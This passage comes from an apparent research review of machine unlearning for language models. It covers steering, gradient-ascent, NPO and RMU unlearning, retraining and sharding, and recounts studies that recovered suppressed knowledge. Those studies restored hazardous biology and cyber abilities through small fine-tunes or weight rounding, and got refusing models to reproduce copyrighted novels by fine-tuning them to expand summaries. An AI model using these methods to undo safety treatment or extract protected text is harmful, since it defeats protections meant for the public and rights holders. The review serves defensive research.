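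This could help someone like Holmen, because it discourages guessing without requiring anyone to locate a false fact. But the feature isn't specific to him, and strengthening it for every question would make the model say it has no information about people it can describe accurately. The operator would therefore need a gate that strengthens the feature only when his name appears, and that gate, like a filter, could confuse him with other people who share his name.

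The most detailed results on facts about particular people come from Turani and colleagues' tests on TOFU. They tried to suppress 40 questions and answers about invented authors in three sizes of Llama model. A higher score on their scale means that the model can give less of the stored answers. Steering raised the smallest model's score from 0.07 to 0.68 and the largest model's from 0.01 to 0.54. Models that had never trained on those authors scored 0.62 and 0.61, respectively. When the researchers kept the gate but replaced the steering with an instruction to refuse, the smallest model scored only 0.13.

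Individual answers were less consistent. One question concerned an author whose father was a florist and whose mother was a game developer. The smallest model's answer was only that his parents' work had shaped his view of the world. The middle model's answer wrongly described his mother as the florist and his father as a chef. The largest model, with eight billion weights, gave both jobs correctly, although the steering was meant to suppress them. A complainant could therefore end up with a vague answer, a new falsehood or the original fact, depending on the model.

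Li and colleagues' results on TOFU add little evidence. Their system reduced the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones from 37.1% to 28.6%, but a model never trained on TOFU's fictitious authors scored 34.4%. The original model had apparently learned hardly anything about them, so the test could not show much forgetting.

Mahmood and colleagues study the case closest to a complaint about a real person. They compute a separate direction for each person and weaken the activation along it only when the activation points unusually far in that direction. However, their published scores come from a later stage that trains this effect into an add-on to the weights, so they are only indirect evidence for live steering. On Llama 3.1 with eight billion weights, indirect questions using nicknames, descriptions or other languages recovered information 20.2% of the time, down from 63.9%.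 The rate was still 32.8% for questions in other languages.

Four of the people were famous musicians who also appear in an independent test. For Taylor Swift, the overlap between the model's answers and the correct ones fell from 0.73 to 0.46 on ordinary questions, but only from 0.90 to 0.80 when the model had to fill in a missing word. The treatment also suppressed information about other musicians that the model should have remembered.

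Some evidence suggests that steering can make a model say less about one person, at least if that person is famous or researchers have recently trained the model on facts about them. None of these experiments holds back a single fact about a private individual while leaving the model's other knowledge of that person intact. This will probably be hard. A direction computed from questions about a person represents the person as a whole more than any one fact, so pushing against it may suppress their home town along with a false claim that they were convicted of a crime. Someone who rarely appears in the training data may not have a distinct direction at all. And if the model is guessing, steering it away from one wrong answer can lead it to another.

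### Use by AI companies

None of these studies reports a provider using steering on a live service in response to complaints. Muhamed, Turani, Li and their colleagues all worked with open models of eight billion weights or fewer, much smaller than the leading commercial ones. Public accounts of the earlier cases, from Hood to Holmen, mention filters, web search and model updates, but not steering. This is weak evidence that companies avoid steering, because they disclose so little about their fixes that a company could be using it without outsiders knowing.

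A filter has practical advantages. A business that rents a model through an API usually cannot access the activations. A filter's list of names can also be reused unchanged when the operator releases a new version of the model. A steering direction is specific to one model, and the best layer and strength vary between models, so the operator has to compute and test the direction and its settings again for each version.

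### Speed, reversal and copies of the weights

Setting up a new request is quick once the tools exist. Turani and colleagues needed between 1.3 and 10.6 minutes on one graphics processor to compute the directions, and each new request repeats that step. Muhamed and colleagues picked features by searching published descriptions for the word "Biology", without any examples of the material to suppress. But training a sparse autoencoder takes far more computing, and good ones exist for only some models. Testing for side effects would take most operators longer than either step.

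Once their steering system was in place, Li and colleagues measured almost the same response time and memory use as without it. Steering is therefore fast enough to use as an interim measure, but the evidence for it is stronger for suppressing a dangerous topic than for handling a complaint about one person.

Steering is also easy to reverse. When the operator deletes the stored direction or switches off the clamp, the original answers return at once. In Turani and colleagues' design, an operator can inspect or withdraw a request, which helps if a complaint is mistaken. The operator must also guard the stored directions, because they derive from the material it is trying to suppress.

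Activation steering leaves the information in the weights. Steering can also bring suppressed answers back. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (Peleg, Alsheich and colleagues, 2026) describes doing this in models treated to forget those answers, and shows that the models still held the information.

Steering therefore cannot protect a fact once other people have the weights, because they can run the model without the gate, the directions or the clamp. RMU and similar methods try to avoid this problem by training the effect into the weights, so every copy includes it.

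## Does changing the weights remove information or only hide it?

Changing the weights mostly hides information, at least with the methods that are quick enough to use after a complaint. Approximate unlearning, a short further training of the existing model, is a compromise between a filter and retraining. It can stop a model from answering questions about the unwanted material at a tiny fraction of the cost of retraining. But since 2024 researchers have repeatedly brought the answers back with a little more training, often on text that doesn't contain them.

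### Training in reverse

In ordinary training, the software shows the model a prompt $x$ and the text $y$ that should follow, and adjusts the weights $\theta$ to make $y$ more probable. Write $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model gives to $y$. Training lowers the prediction loss, $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, which is large when the model finds the right text unlikely. *Gradient ascent* flips the sign of that loss for the forget set $F$:

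$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{GA}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big],$$

where $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all the pairs in $F$. The software pushes this number down, which makes the unwanted text less and less probable. The idea is that if training on a document raised its probability, training in the opposite direction should undo the effect.

The logarithm of a probability has no lowest value. It is −0.69 when the probability is one half and −13.8 when it is one in a million, so further reductions still count as progress long after any user would have stopped seeing the answer. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) use a simple classifier in *Negative Preference Optimization* to show that the weights keep changing at a steady rate even after the model has all but ruled an answer out. These continued changes damage the model's other abilities.

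In a test on the invented authors in the TOFU benchmark, the model's general usefulness soon dropped to zero and it began to write gibberish, a failure called catastrophic collapse. Its forgetting score improved briefly and then got worse, because the score measures how closely the model resembles one retrained without those authors, and a retrained model doesn't write gibberish.

Gradient ascent also treats every word of a document alike. Ren and colleagues give the example of a sentence stating the birth year of an invented book's author. Only the title and the year are worth forgetting, but the method also makes the model worse at producing phrases like "was born in", which it needs for writing about other people. According to Shankar and colleagues, the method starts a new path rather than retracing the path of the original training, and it leaves the model's internal representations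 largely intact.

### What the retain set is for

Nearly all methods therefore add a second term, calculated on the retain set $R$:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{forget}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}.$$

The number $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. The simplest version of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}}$ is the ordinary prediction loss on $R$, so the model keeps training on the material it should retain during unlearning. Another version penalises any change from the original model's next-token probabilities on $R$.

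Choosing a good retain set is difficult. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), which introduced a widely used test of hazardous knowledge, describes trying to protect harmless biology by using biology papers as the retain set. Unlearning worked better with general Wikipedia text, because text too close to the forget set taught the model some of the hazardous material again. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025) cites measurements showing that the biology forget and retain sets share 20.8% of their individual words, and the cybersecurity sets share 27.5%.

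But Ren and colleagues report a study in which models were damaged less when the retain and forget sets had similar sentence structures. The findings are compatible because a retain set helps if it repeats the grammar of the forget set ("Who is the author of…") but hurts if it repeats the subject. An operator handling a complaint about one person could fairly easily write sentences with the same structure about other people. This is harder with dangerous biology, because the harmless text that most needs protecting is also the text most likely to bring back the hazardous knowledge.

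### Negative preference optimisation

Negative preference optimisation, or NPO, keeps the aim of gradient ascent but makes the push fade as it succeeds. It comes from a method of training models on pairs of answers, one that people preferred and one that they didn't. NPO uses only the rejected answers, and the forget set supplies them. Its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in F}\left[\log\left(1 + \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right].$$

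Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the original model, frozen for comparison, and $\beta$ is a positive number the developer chooses. The ratio inside the brackets, $r$, starts at 1 and falls as the model gives the unwanted text less probability. Unlike the loss for gradient ascent, this loss can't go below zero.

Taking the derivative shows what has changed. NPO pushes in the same direction as gradient ascent, but it multiplies the push from each example by

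$$w = \frac{2r^\beta}{1 + r^\beta}.$$

At the start, $r = 1$ and $w = 1$, so NPO and gradient ascent take the same first step. With $\beta = 1$, once an answer is a hundredth as probable as it was originally, $w$ has dropped to about 0.02 and NPO nearly stops training on that example. With $\beta = 0.1$, $w$ is still 0.77 at that point. As $\beta$ approaches zero, $w$ stays near 1 and NPO approaches gradient ascent.

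Zhang and colleagues prove, under simplifying assumptions, that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. It was the first method to get reasonable results on TOFU when forgetting half of the data or more, while earlier methods struggled with a tenth. NPO only delays the collapse, so the developer still has to decide when to stop training.

Neither loss specifies what the model should write instead, which helps explain why models trained this way tend to make up answers. To address this, some methods also train the model on "I don't know" or a harmless substitute answer.

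### Scrambling the internal signals

Representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU, works on the model's activations instead of on its answers. Let $h_\theta(x)$ be the activation that text $x$ produces at a chosen layer, and $h_{\text{ref}}(x)$ the activation in the original model. As Ren and colleagues write it, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RMU}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\in F}\big\lVert h_\theta(x) - c\,u \big\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{x\in R}\big\lVert h_\theta(x) - h_{\text{ref}}(x)\big\rVert^2 .$$

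The double bars with the small 2 mean squared distance. The vector $u$ is a random direction of length one, fixed at the start, and $c$ sets how far along it the activation should go. The first term pushes the activations for hazardous text towards that meaningless point, which leaves the later layers little information they can use. The second term keeps the activations for ordinary text where they were, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* used $c = 7.5$ and $\alpha = 1{,}200$ in its tests, so even a small change to the activations for ordinary text was heavily penalized.

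An early version of *The WMDP Benchmark* reports results for CUT, a forerunner of RMU. CUT targeted the difference between how the model represents being a novice in a subject and being an expert in it. The table compares its effects on Zephyr, an open model with seven billion weights, with those of LLMU, a method based on gradient ascent. Guessing would score 25% on the first three tests. The last rates the model's conversation on a ten-point scale.

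| Zephyr 7B | Hazardous biology | Hazardous cybersecurity | General knowledge | Conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 65.5% | 42.9% | 58.5% | 7.33 |
| After LLMU | 59.5% | 38.2% | 45.2% | 1.00 |
| After CUT | 29.3% | 24.9% | 57.0% | 7.20 |

LLMU ruined the model's ability to hold a conversation and barely reduced its hazardous knowledge. CUT did far better. To check whether the information was still in the model, the researchers trained simple classifiers to pick out the right answer from its activations. The classifiers did only slightly better than guessing, and the researchers concluded that CUT had done more than hide the knowledge.

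Activations grow longer in a model's deeper layers, and Ren and colleagues describe work showing that RMU training becomes unstable there if the fixed target is short. Scaling the target to the length of the original activation fixes this.

Later methods do better on the same benchmark. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) describes one that left both tested models with lower scores than RMU did on hazardous biology and cybersecurity, and slightly higher scores on general knowledge. A low score on a multiple-choice test is good evidence that the model no longer picks the right answer, but it isn't evidence about what further training would bring back.

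### What came back in 2024

In 2024, several groups tried to recover suppressed information, and most succeeded easily. Doshi and Stickland (2024) tested two unlearning methods, LLMU and RMU, in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* Rewording a question in simple ways, or adding five worked examples before it, could raise the model's accuracy more than tenfold. Further training on unrelated data restored almost all of the model's original performance.

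*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger, used a more careful design. They divided the facts a model was supposed to forget into two groups, chosen so that knowing one group didn't help with the other. After applying an unlearning method, they fine-tuned the model on the first group and tested it on the second. For facts from the model's original training, accuracy on the second group returned close to its level before unlearning.

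The supposedly forgotten facts came back even when Deeb and Roger made the treatment strong enough to seriously damage the model's other abilities. They tested stronger treatment because the retain set limits how much the model changes, which might have explained why the facts came back.

Hu and colleagues, as summarised by Ren and colleagues, showed that fine-tuning on a small amount of benign text about a related subject was enough to bring the information back. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki and colleagues restored most of the hazardous abilities of models treated with RMU by fine-tuning them on ten unrelated examples. This casts doubt on the optimistic reading of the classifier test for CUT, because information that a simple classifier cannot find can still be in the weights.

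Rounding a model's weights can bring back knowledge it was meant to forget, without any further training. Operators often compress models this way so that they need less memory and run faster. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that models treated with methods that try to protect their other abilities kept on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After rounding to four bits per weight, which leaves 16 possible values, the average rose to 83%.

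This probably happens because those methods change each weight only slightly. Suppose the compressed format allows only multiples of 0.1, and the treatment has moved a weight from 0.42 to 0.44. Both values round to 0.4, so compression erases the change. An operator who routinely compresses models to cut costs could therefore undo the treatment, and would find out only by testing the compressed version as well.

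### Signs that the model still recognises the material

Ren and colleagues point to an experiment on TOFU to explain why so little training can undo so much of the treatment. The experiment used questions about three groups of invented authors: those the model should forget, those it should keep and those it had never seen. The model's activations for all three groups were similar at first. After treatment, the activations for kept and never-seen authors were still close together, but those for the authors it should forget had moved well away.

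When researchers put a question about a forgotten author next to an ordinary question, the model often failed at the ordinary one too. A model that had really lost those authors should treat them like authors it had never been trained on. Ren and colleagues conclude that the forgotten material instead acts as a signal that makes the model behave as if it knew nothing whenever that material appears in the prompt.

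Two other findings they report fit this explanation. In one study, changing randomly chosen weights worked as well as changing the weights that supposedly stored the information. In another, using a random 5% of the forget set gave similar results to using all of it. Leaving out 95% of the documents should matter a great deal if forgetting means subtracting each document's contribution, but much less if the model only has to learn which subject should trigger the behaviour.

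This makes the usual classification of methods misleading. Ren and colleagues sort methods by purpose, with gradient ascent and NPO aimed at removal and RMU at suppression, but argue that the first group also ends up suppressing. They add that no theory guarantees that these methods remove information, and no direct experimental evidence shows that they do. Shankar and colleagues, covering research up to mid-2026, reach a similar conclusion about methods that estimate each document's influence on the weights. Those methods reach deeper but rely on an approximation that holds only loosely in large models.

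### Copying the behaviour into a fresh model

The most promising defence assumes that the treated model still holds the information. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) use the treated model as a teacher to train a second model, the student, from random weights. The student learns to match the teacher's outputs without access to its weights, so it cannot pick up information that the teacher holds but its outputs don't reveal.

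They first showed why something this drastic might be necessary. They took a model that had learned unwanted material and trained it to imitate a model that had never seen it, which is an ideal target for unlearning. The outputs came to match, but a little fine-tuning quickly restored the unwanted ability. A student that started from random weights and learned from the same kind of outputs was much more resistant. So two models can give practically the same answers and still differ greatly in what they could do after a few hours of training.

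Training a student from scratch takes a lot of computing. A less demanding version adds random noise to a copy of the treated model, which damages the weights without wiping them completely, and then trains that copy to match the teacher. Adding more noise makes the result more robust but requires more computing. At the strongest setting, the result resisted fine-tuning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60–80% of the computing. These findings come from small models on language and arithmetic tasks, but the method also helped on the more realistic benchmark of hazardous knowledge.

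Even with a saving of 20–40%, this defence is much closer to retraining than to a quick repair. An operator could justify it for dangerous biology, perhaps once for each new model, but would struggle to justify it for a single complaint about a birthday. If the teacher still reveals the answer to a reworded question after the first treatment, the student may also learn it from the teacher's outputs during distillation.

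"Distillation" can also refer to methods in which a teacher guides further training of the *existing* model, as Lizzo and Heck describe. These methods start from the old weights, so they lack the property that makes a fresh student robust.

### Whole novels after a change of task

*Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (Liu and Mireshghallah, 2026) is the largest demonstration that training can hide text without removing it. The study tested GPT-4o, Gemini-2.5-Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors. All three models normally refuse to recite long passages from such books.

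The researchers divided the books into passages of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o summarise each one. They then fine-tuned the models to turn a summary into a full passage in the author's style, a capability that a company selling writing software might reasonably want. They tested the models on summaries from books outside the fine-tuning data and collected 100 attempts at each passage.

Their measure is the share of a book's words that the attempts reproduce between them. Software finds runs of at least five consecutive words that an attempt shares with the book, discards anything that was already in the summary, and marks the remaining matched words in the book as reproduced.

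Some five-word matches will be accidental because the run is so short. To estimate how many, the researchers scored books against text that the fine-tuned models had written for unrelated books, and the average was 11.1%. GPT-4o without fine-tuning averaged 7.36% across the 81 books and never produced a matching run longer than 26 words, so it effectively reproduced nothing. Because of the cost, the researchers ran this baseline in full only for GPT-4o, but a preliminary check found the same behaviour in the other two models.

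For 30 of the books, the researchers fine-tuned each model on other works by the same author, and average coverage rose to 35.2%. For the other 51 books, by 32 authors, they fine-tuned only on novels by Haruki Murakami, and average coverage was 48.5%. The second average was probably higher because that group includes more bestsellers, and coverage rose with a book's popularity.

The table shows five of the books in the Murakami experiment. The last column gives the longest run of words that a fine-tuned model reproduced exactly in a single attempt.

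| Book | GPT-4o, not fine-tuned | GPT-4o | Gemini-2.5-Pro | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Longest run, in words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | 7.9% | 91.9% | 75.9% | 63.3% | 394 |
| *The Hunger Games* | 9.8% | 79.2% | 67.0% | 57.2% | 467 |
| *The Handmaid's Tale* | 6.3% | 72.3% | 70.8% | 50.6% | 425 |
| *Sapiens* | 8.5% | 68.1% | 85.1% | 74.4% | 445 |
| *Human Acts* | 6.3% | 25.4% | 29.0% | 26.1% | 36 |

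The averages make the copying look more continuous than it was. In the Murakami experiment, about three-quarters of the covered words were in runs of five to nine words, and 5.6% were in runs of 50 or more. The result for *Human Acts* is not far above what chance would produce. But GPT-4o produced 68.9% of *Coraline* in runs of more than 50 words, which chance can't plausibly explain.

The models also tended to memorise the same books, with closely correlated scores for each book, although three different companies had trained them. They often produced a passage other than the one requested. For example, summaries of 23 different parts of *Midnight's Children* all led to the same passage. Liu and Mireshghallah think that models store such text by association, so that a similar theme or plot can prompt a model to produce it.

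Coverage was almost the same with five randomly chosen pairs of training author and test author as it was after fine-tuning on Murakami. The researchers then fine-tuned on two sources with no copyright problem and tested on *The Handmaid's Tale*. Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels worked about as well as Murakami's. Fine-tuning on the same number of machine-written stories raised coverage only marginally and produced almost no long runs.

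Their explanation is that Woolf's novels were almost certainly in the models' original training data and the machine-written stories were not, so only the novels restored the models' access to what they had stored. That is plausible, but the control covers only one book. The machine-written stories are also in much simpler prose than Woolf's, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of simpler prose from the effect of being absent from the training data.

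### The same model at three stages

The companies behind GPT-4o and Gemini don't release the versions of their models from before safety training, so outsiders can't see what that training changed. Meta released the 405-billion-weight Llama 3.1 both as a base model, which has had only the first stage of training, and as an instruction-tuned model, which Meta trained further to follow requests and behave safely. Liu and Mireshghallah measured the same books in both models, and again in the instruction-tuned model after fine-tuning it on Murakami.

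| Llama 3.1 405B | Coverage of the test books |
|---|---|
| Base model | Up to 92.0%, with as many as 2,680 words in a row |
| Instruction-tuned | 10.5% to 24.5% |
| Instruction-tuned, then fine-tuned on Murakami | 49.7% to 80.3% |

Two French novels followed the same pattern, even though all the fine-tuning text was in English.

The study is relevant to approximate unlearning because it also involves further training that changes what a model writes. It does not test an unlearning method, however. Nobody had applied NPO or RMU to these books, and the training that suppressed them had many other purposes. That training reduced coverage to near the level expected by chance, which many unlearning researchers would report as success, but changing the task reversed most of the reduction. The models were also far larger than the seven-billion-weight models used in most unlearning research.

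### Taught again, or recovered?

A fair objection to all these experiments is that the model may have learned the answers from the fine-tuning, in which case giving them does not show that the earlier treatment failed. This objection is decisive against any experiment that tests a model on the same questions used to fine-tune it.

The design that Deeb and Roger used avoids the problem, since the facts in the test are never in the fine-tuning data. They also compare the treated model with the original after giving both the same extra training:

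$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the treated model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}.$$

Both accuracies are for the held-back facts. If the original model scores 65% after the extra training and the treated model scores 60%, the recovery rate is 92%. On a test with four options, a model with nothing left would still get 25% by guessing, which in this example would be a recovery rate of 38%. In the paper's tests, the recovery rate was above 88% for all the facts from the models' original training, far higher than guessing would give in this example.

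Fine-tuning on unrelated text, as Doshi and Stickland did, is another way to rule out that the fine-tuning itself taught the model the information, because ten examples about something else can't teach it virology. Compression rules this out even more clearly. Rounding a model's weights adds no information, so any knowledge that reappears afterwards was already in the model.

For the novels, the main worry is that the summaries gave the text away, since nobody can guess 400 consecutive words of *The Handmaid's Tale*. Liu and Mireshghallah checked whether models produced longer copies when the summaries shared more words, names or meaning with the original passage. The correlations were all close to zero across 73,170 combinations of passage and model. Together with the evidence from the machine-written stories, this makes it very unlikely that the fine-tuning taught the models the books.

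Some attacks can supply the information they appear to extract. Researchers with full access to a model can adjust the numbers that represent a prompt until the model produces a chosen answer. Ren and colleagues cite work showing that this method can make a model output text it has never seen. A test that uses it would therefore indicate a leak even if the model did not contain the information.

Researchers can also give the same fine-tuning to the altered model and to a model that never learned the material, then compare how quickly they improve. Lee and colleagues could do this because they had trained small models on filtered data. Large commercial models usually have no such counterpart.

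How much the distinction matters depends on the complaint. If the complaint is about a home address, relearning does the complainant little harm, because anyone who teaches the model the address must already know it. Recovery could do more harm, because a customer who fine-tunes the model for customer service might bring the address back by accident. With dangerous knowledge, even relearning can matter if a few public papers are enough to restore abilities that go well beyond what the papers contain.

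### Speed, and what to keep for a rollback

The training is short. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* reports runs of 150 steps, with four texts at a time, on a model with seven billion weights. CUT changed only three layers, which saved enough memory to use it on a model with 34 billion weights. These methods are still slower than activation steering. *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning* (2025) says RMU takes a lot of computation because it has to process both sets of data and calculate how each weight should change.

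Most of the operator's time goes into assembling the forget set and a suitable retain set, trying several strengths, and checking that the new model still does everything the old one did. Ren and colleagues say this last check should use the company's own release tests, since the small sets of questions in unlearning benchmarks can miss real damage. The operator also has to test any compressed version separately. All this realistically takes days or weeks, so a filter has to suppress the information in the meantime.

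Reversing the treatment exactly is easy if the operator has kept the original weights, because loading them again restores the old answers. At two bytes per weight, a model with 34 billion weights takes up 68 gigabytes, which costs little to store.

An adapter makes this easier. Instead of changing a large table of weights $W_0$, the software leaves it frozen and trains two thin tables, $B$ and $A$, whose product it adds to the original. As Lizzo and Heck write it, the layer turns an input $x$ into

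$$h = W_0x + BAx.$$

If $W_0$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If $B$ has 16 columns and $A$ has 16 rows, together they hold 131,072, or 0.8% as many. An operator can keep one adapter for each request and detach it if the complaint turns out to be mistaken. But $W_0$ hasn't changed, so, as Ren and colleagues point out, an adapter can't erase anything, whatever loss the developer used to train it. Anyone who receives the model with the adapter as a separate file can detach it.

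A careful provider would also keep the forget set, the retain set, the settings and the test results, because the next version of the model will need the same treatment. The provider also needs a record of which customers have fine-tuned the old weights, since changing the main model doesn't change their versions. But the forget set and the original weights both contain the information that was meant to be removed. Deleting both makes an exact rollback impossible, so a provider that wants to keep that option still holds the information, and has to restrict access to the files and set a date for destroying them.

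## What does retraining without the data remove, and how long does it take?

Retraining from scratch removes the influence of every document the operator finds and deletes, because the new model starts from random weights and never trains on them. The new model can still learn the information from copies the operator missed, or work it out from other text. Training takes days for a small research model. For a commercial model, the whole process probably takes months, since a removal request usually has to wait for the next planned training run.

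Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Unlearning*, explain why people trust retraining more than other methods. Training involves chance, so the same data can produce different weights and different data can produce similar ones. Nobody can therefore tell from the weights whether the data included a certain document. A person who asks for deletion has to rely on the procedure, and retraining from scratch without the document is the most convincing one available.

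### From a complaint to a list of documents

To act on a complaint about an answer, a song or a book, an operator needs a list of files to delete. *What to Forget in Unlearning?* (Jha, Allouah and colleagues, 2026) studies how to get from the complaint to that list. Its benchmark, CLEANSLATE, covers 4,616 songs from the American charts between 1970 and 2025 and 50 books.

Text from a famous work gets copied into many kinds of documents. Parts of "Never Gonna Give You Up" appear in at least 147 documents in a single collection of training text. The lyrics also appear in a Python file on GitHub, a news report about a flash mob and a restaurant review that uses the chorus to describe a sandwich. Newer works spread quickly too. Morgan Wallen released "Smile" on 31 December 2024, and a web crawl from January 2025 already contained the complete lyrics, with some passages matching at least 10,000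 times.

Searching for text that matches a work also finds documents that have nothing to do with it. "Red Terror" by The Weeknd quotes a poem from 1910, so about a fifth of the song matches a collection older than the song itself. An operator who deleted every match would also delete the poem.

Jha and colleagues tested whether ordinary search tools can build a good list. They took six models with 7 to 32 billion weights and picked 50 works that each model could partly reproduce. They searched the training text for those works, turned the results into a forget set and applied SimNPO, a variant of negative preference optimisation. They then counted the passages that the model could still continue, meaning that, given 100 characters of the work, it assigned a probability of at least 0.1% to the next 100. The table gives the average reduction in such passages.

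| Source of the forget set | Reduction for the requested works | Reduction for other works |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search of the main training text | 21.4% | 23.4% |
| Keyword search of text from a later training stage | 20.5% | 26.1% |
| Exact matches in text from a later training stage | 21.6% | 26.2% |
| The test passages themselves | 99.4% | 86.3% |

With the search tools, the treatment suppressed other songs and books slightly more than the ones it was meant to suppress. Directly supplying the test passages suppressed nearly everything, including most of what the model should have kept.

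The low removal rates are partly due to the unlearning method, not just the search tools. With the forget sets from the first row, an unlearning method called UNDIAL reduced the requested works by 98.2% on three of the models, compared with 10.5% for SimNPO, but it also reduced the other works by 83.5%. CLEANSLATE tests a search and an unlearning method together, and Jha and colleagues did not retrain any model without the documents they found. Their evidence on how widely the text spreads still applies to retraining, because an operator who deletes only the official lyrics page leaves most of the copies in place.

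### Five days of training, and everything after it

The operator also has to delete near-duplicates, such as reposts with a few changed words. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) describes a design for handling deletion requests that finds near-duplicates by giving each document a short fingerprint, so that similar texts have similar fingerprints. The design uses a second search to find paraphrases.

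*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) provides the most useful public figures on what retraining requires. The team filtered hazardous biology out of a collection of 410 million documents and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. Their filter used a list of 6,178 technical terms. If a document contained at least two of them, the filter either discarded it or passed it to a classifier for review. In tests on labelled documents, the list caught 98% of the hazardous ones, but roughly half of the documents it flagged were harmless. Without the classifier, the filter discarded 8.42% of the main collection, or about 35 million documents.

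Filtering took about a day and a half on 80 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Each training run then took about five days on 128 of them, and the contract for all the project's runs came to $476,000. O'Brien and colleagues estimate the number of arithmetic operations in a run as

$$C \approx 8.32\,P D,$$

where $P$ is the number of weights and $D$ the number of tokens in the training text. With 6.9 billion weights and 550 billion tokens, that comes to about $3.1 \times 10^{22}$. A model with ten times the weights and ten times the text would need a hundred times as much computing. At the same efficiency, it would take almost 17 months on the same cluster, or five days on 12,800 chips.

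Those five days cover only the first stage of training. O'Brien and colleagues did not train their models as chatbots afterwards, but an operator has to repeat the chatbot training and the safety training that goes with it. Skipping this later training would cause new complaints. In Liu and Mireshghallah's comparison of Llama 3.1 versions, the one without it reproduced far more of the test books.

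Next the operator has to run its release tests, move users to the new model and retire the old one. Until the old model is retired, people can still get the deleted material from it. Business customers may have built products around the old model, and any copies they fine-tuned need replacing too.

Release dates give a rough idea of how long this takes. According to documents that O'Brien and colleagues cite, Anthropic published a safety report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and described the safeguards for its successor, Claude Opus 4, three months later, in May. Ahmed and colleagues could still extract books from Claude 3.7 Sonnet that August and September. A new version may also reuse the old model's first stage of training and so retain what that model learned from the documents, and outsiders usually can't tell whether it does. Someone who asks for deletion may therefore have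 to wait through several releases, protected only by an interim measure.

### Batches, and the next crawl

A full training run costs about the same whether the operator has deleted one document or a million, so it makes sense to collect deletion requests and apply them all at the next run. The drawback is that the first person to ask waits longest.

As with a retrieval store, the next crawl can bring back a deleted document, along with any copies that have appeared since. Downloading a public dataset again can do the same. O'Brien and colleagues trained on a web collection that another company had cleaned, so deleting a document from their own copy would not have removed it from a fresh download.

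The operator needs a permanent record of each request to apply to every new collection. It should include at least the addresses, fingerprints of the text, and what the person asked to have deleted. X proposes a signed log, which nobody can edit afterwards, of every request, the action taken and the test results. Such a record identifies people who have complained, as a blocklist does. Storing fingerprints instead of full text helps, but someone with a copy of the text could still compute its fingerprint and look for a match. Computing the fingerprints with a secret key prevents this, and X requires one for the fingerprints in the system's training logs.

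### Splitting the model into shards

Operators could handle deletion requests sooner if each one required repeating only part of the training. Bourtoule and colleagues designed SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated") training to do this. The operator divides the data into shards and trains a separate model on each. To answer a question, the system combines the models' predictions, most simply by majority vote. To delete a document, the operator retrains only the model whose shard contains it.

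Dividing each shard into slices saves more time. The operator trains each model on its shard one slice at a time and saves the weights before adding each new slice. Retraining can then start from the last save before the document was added, though keeping these saves takes extra storage.

With 20 equal shards, deleting one document means repeating a twentieth of the training. Requests handled together soon use up that advantage. If $k$ documents fall at random among $S$ shards, the average number of shards that need retraining is

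$$S\left[1 - \left(1 - \frac{1}{S}\right)^k\right].$$

For 50 deletions and 20 shards, this is $20 \times (1 - 0.95^{50}) \approx 18.5$.

| Documents deleted together | Shards to retrain, out of 20 | Share of a full retraining, ignoring slices |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 50 | 18.5 | 92% |
| 147 | Nearly 20 | Over 99.9% |

The last row uses the number of documents that contained parts of "Never Gonna Give You Up". A complaint about the song would affect practically every shard, unless the operator had put all those documents in the same one. Bourtoule and colleagues similarly suggest grouping the data of people who are likely to ask for deletion, so that their requests affect fewer models.

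Batching requests still saves computing. Retraining one shard separately for each of fifty requests uses as much computing as two and a half full runs, while handling all fifty in a single batch uses about 0.92 of a full run. Bourtoule and colleagues found that sharding stops saving time once the number of requests reaches about three times the number of shards.

The SISA experiments used 20 shards with 50 slices each. On shopping records, SISA handled eight deletion requests 4.63 times as fast as full retraining, and on photographs of house numbers it handled 18 requests 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both. On ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs, SISA handled 39 requests only 1.36 times as fast, and the share of pictures with the right label among the model's top five guesses fell by 19.45 percentage points. Starting from a model already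 trained on other images reduced that loss to about two points, but SISA could not then remove what the model had learned from those other images.

All these systems choose from a list of labels, so their shard models can vote. *Machine Unlearning in Learned Databases* (2023) describes having to invent other ways to combine shard models for different tasks, such as adding up their answers to counting queries. A chatbot built from 20 shard models would have to combine their probabilities for every token. If each model were as large as the original, producing an answer would take about 20 times as much computation. Each model would also have learned from only a twentieth of the text.

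### Replaying a training run

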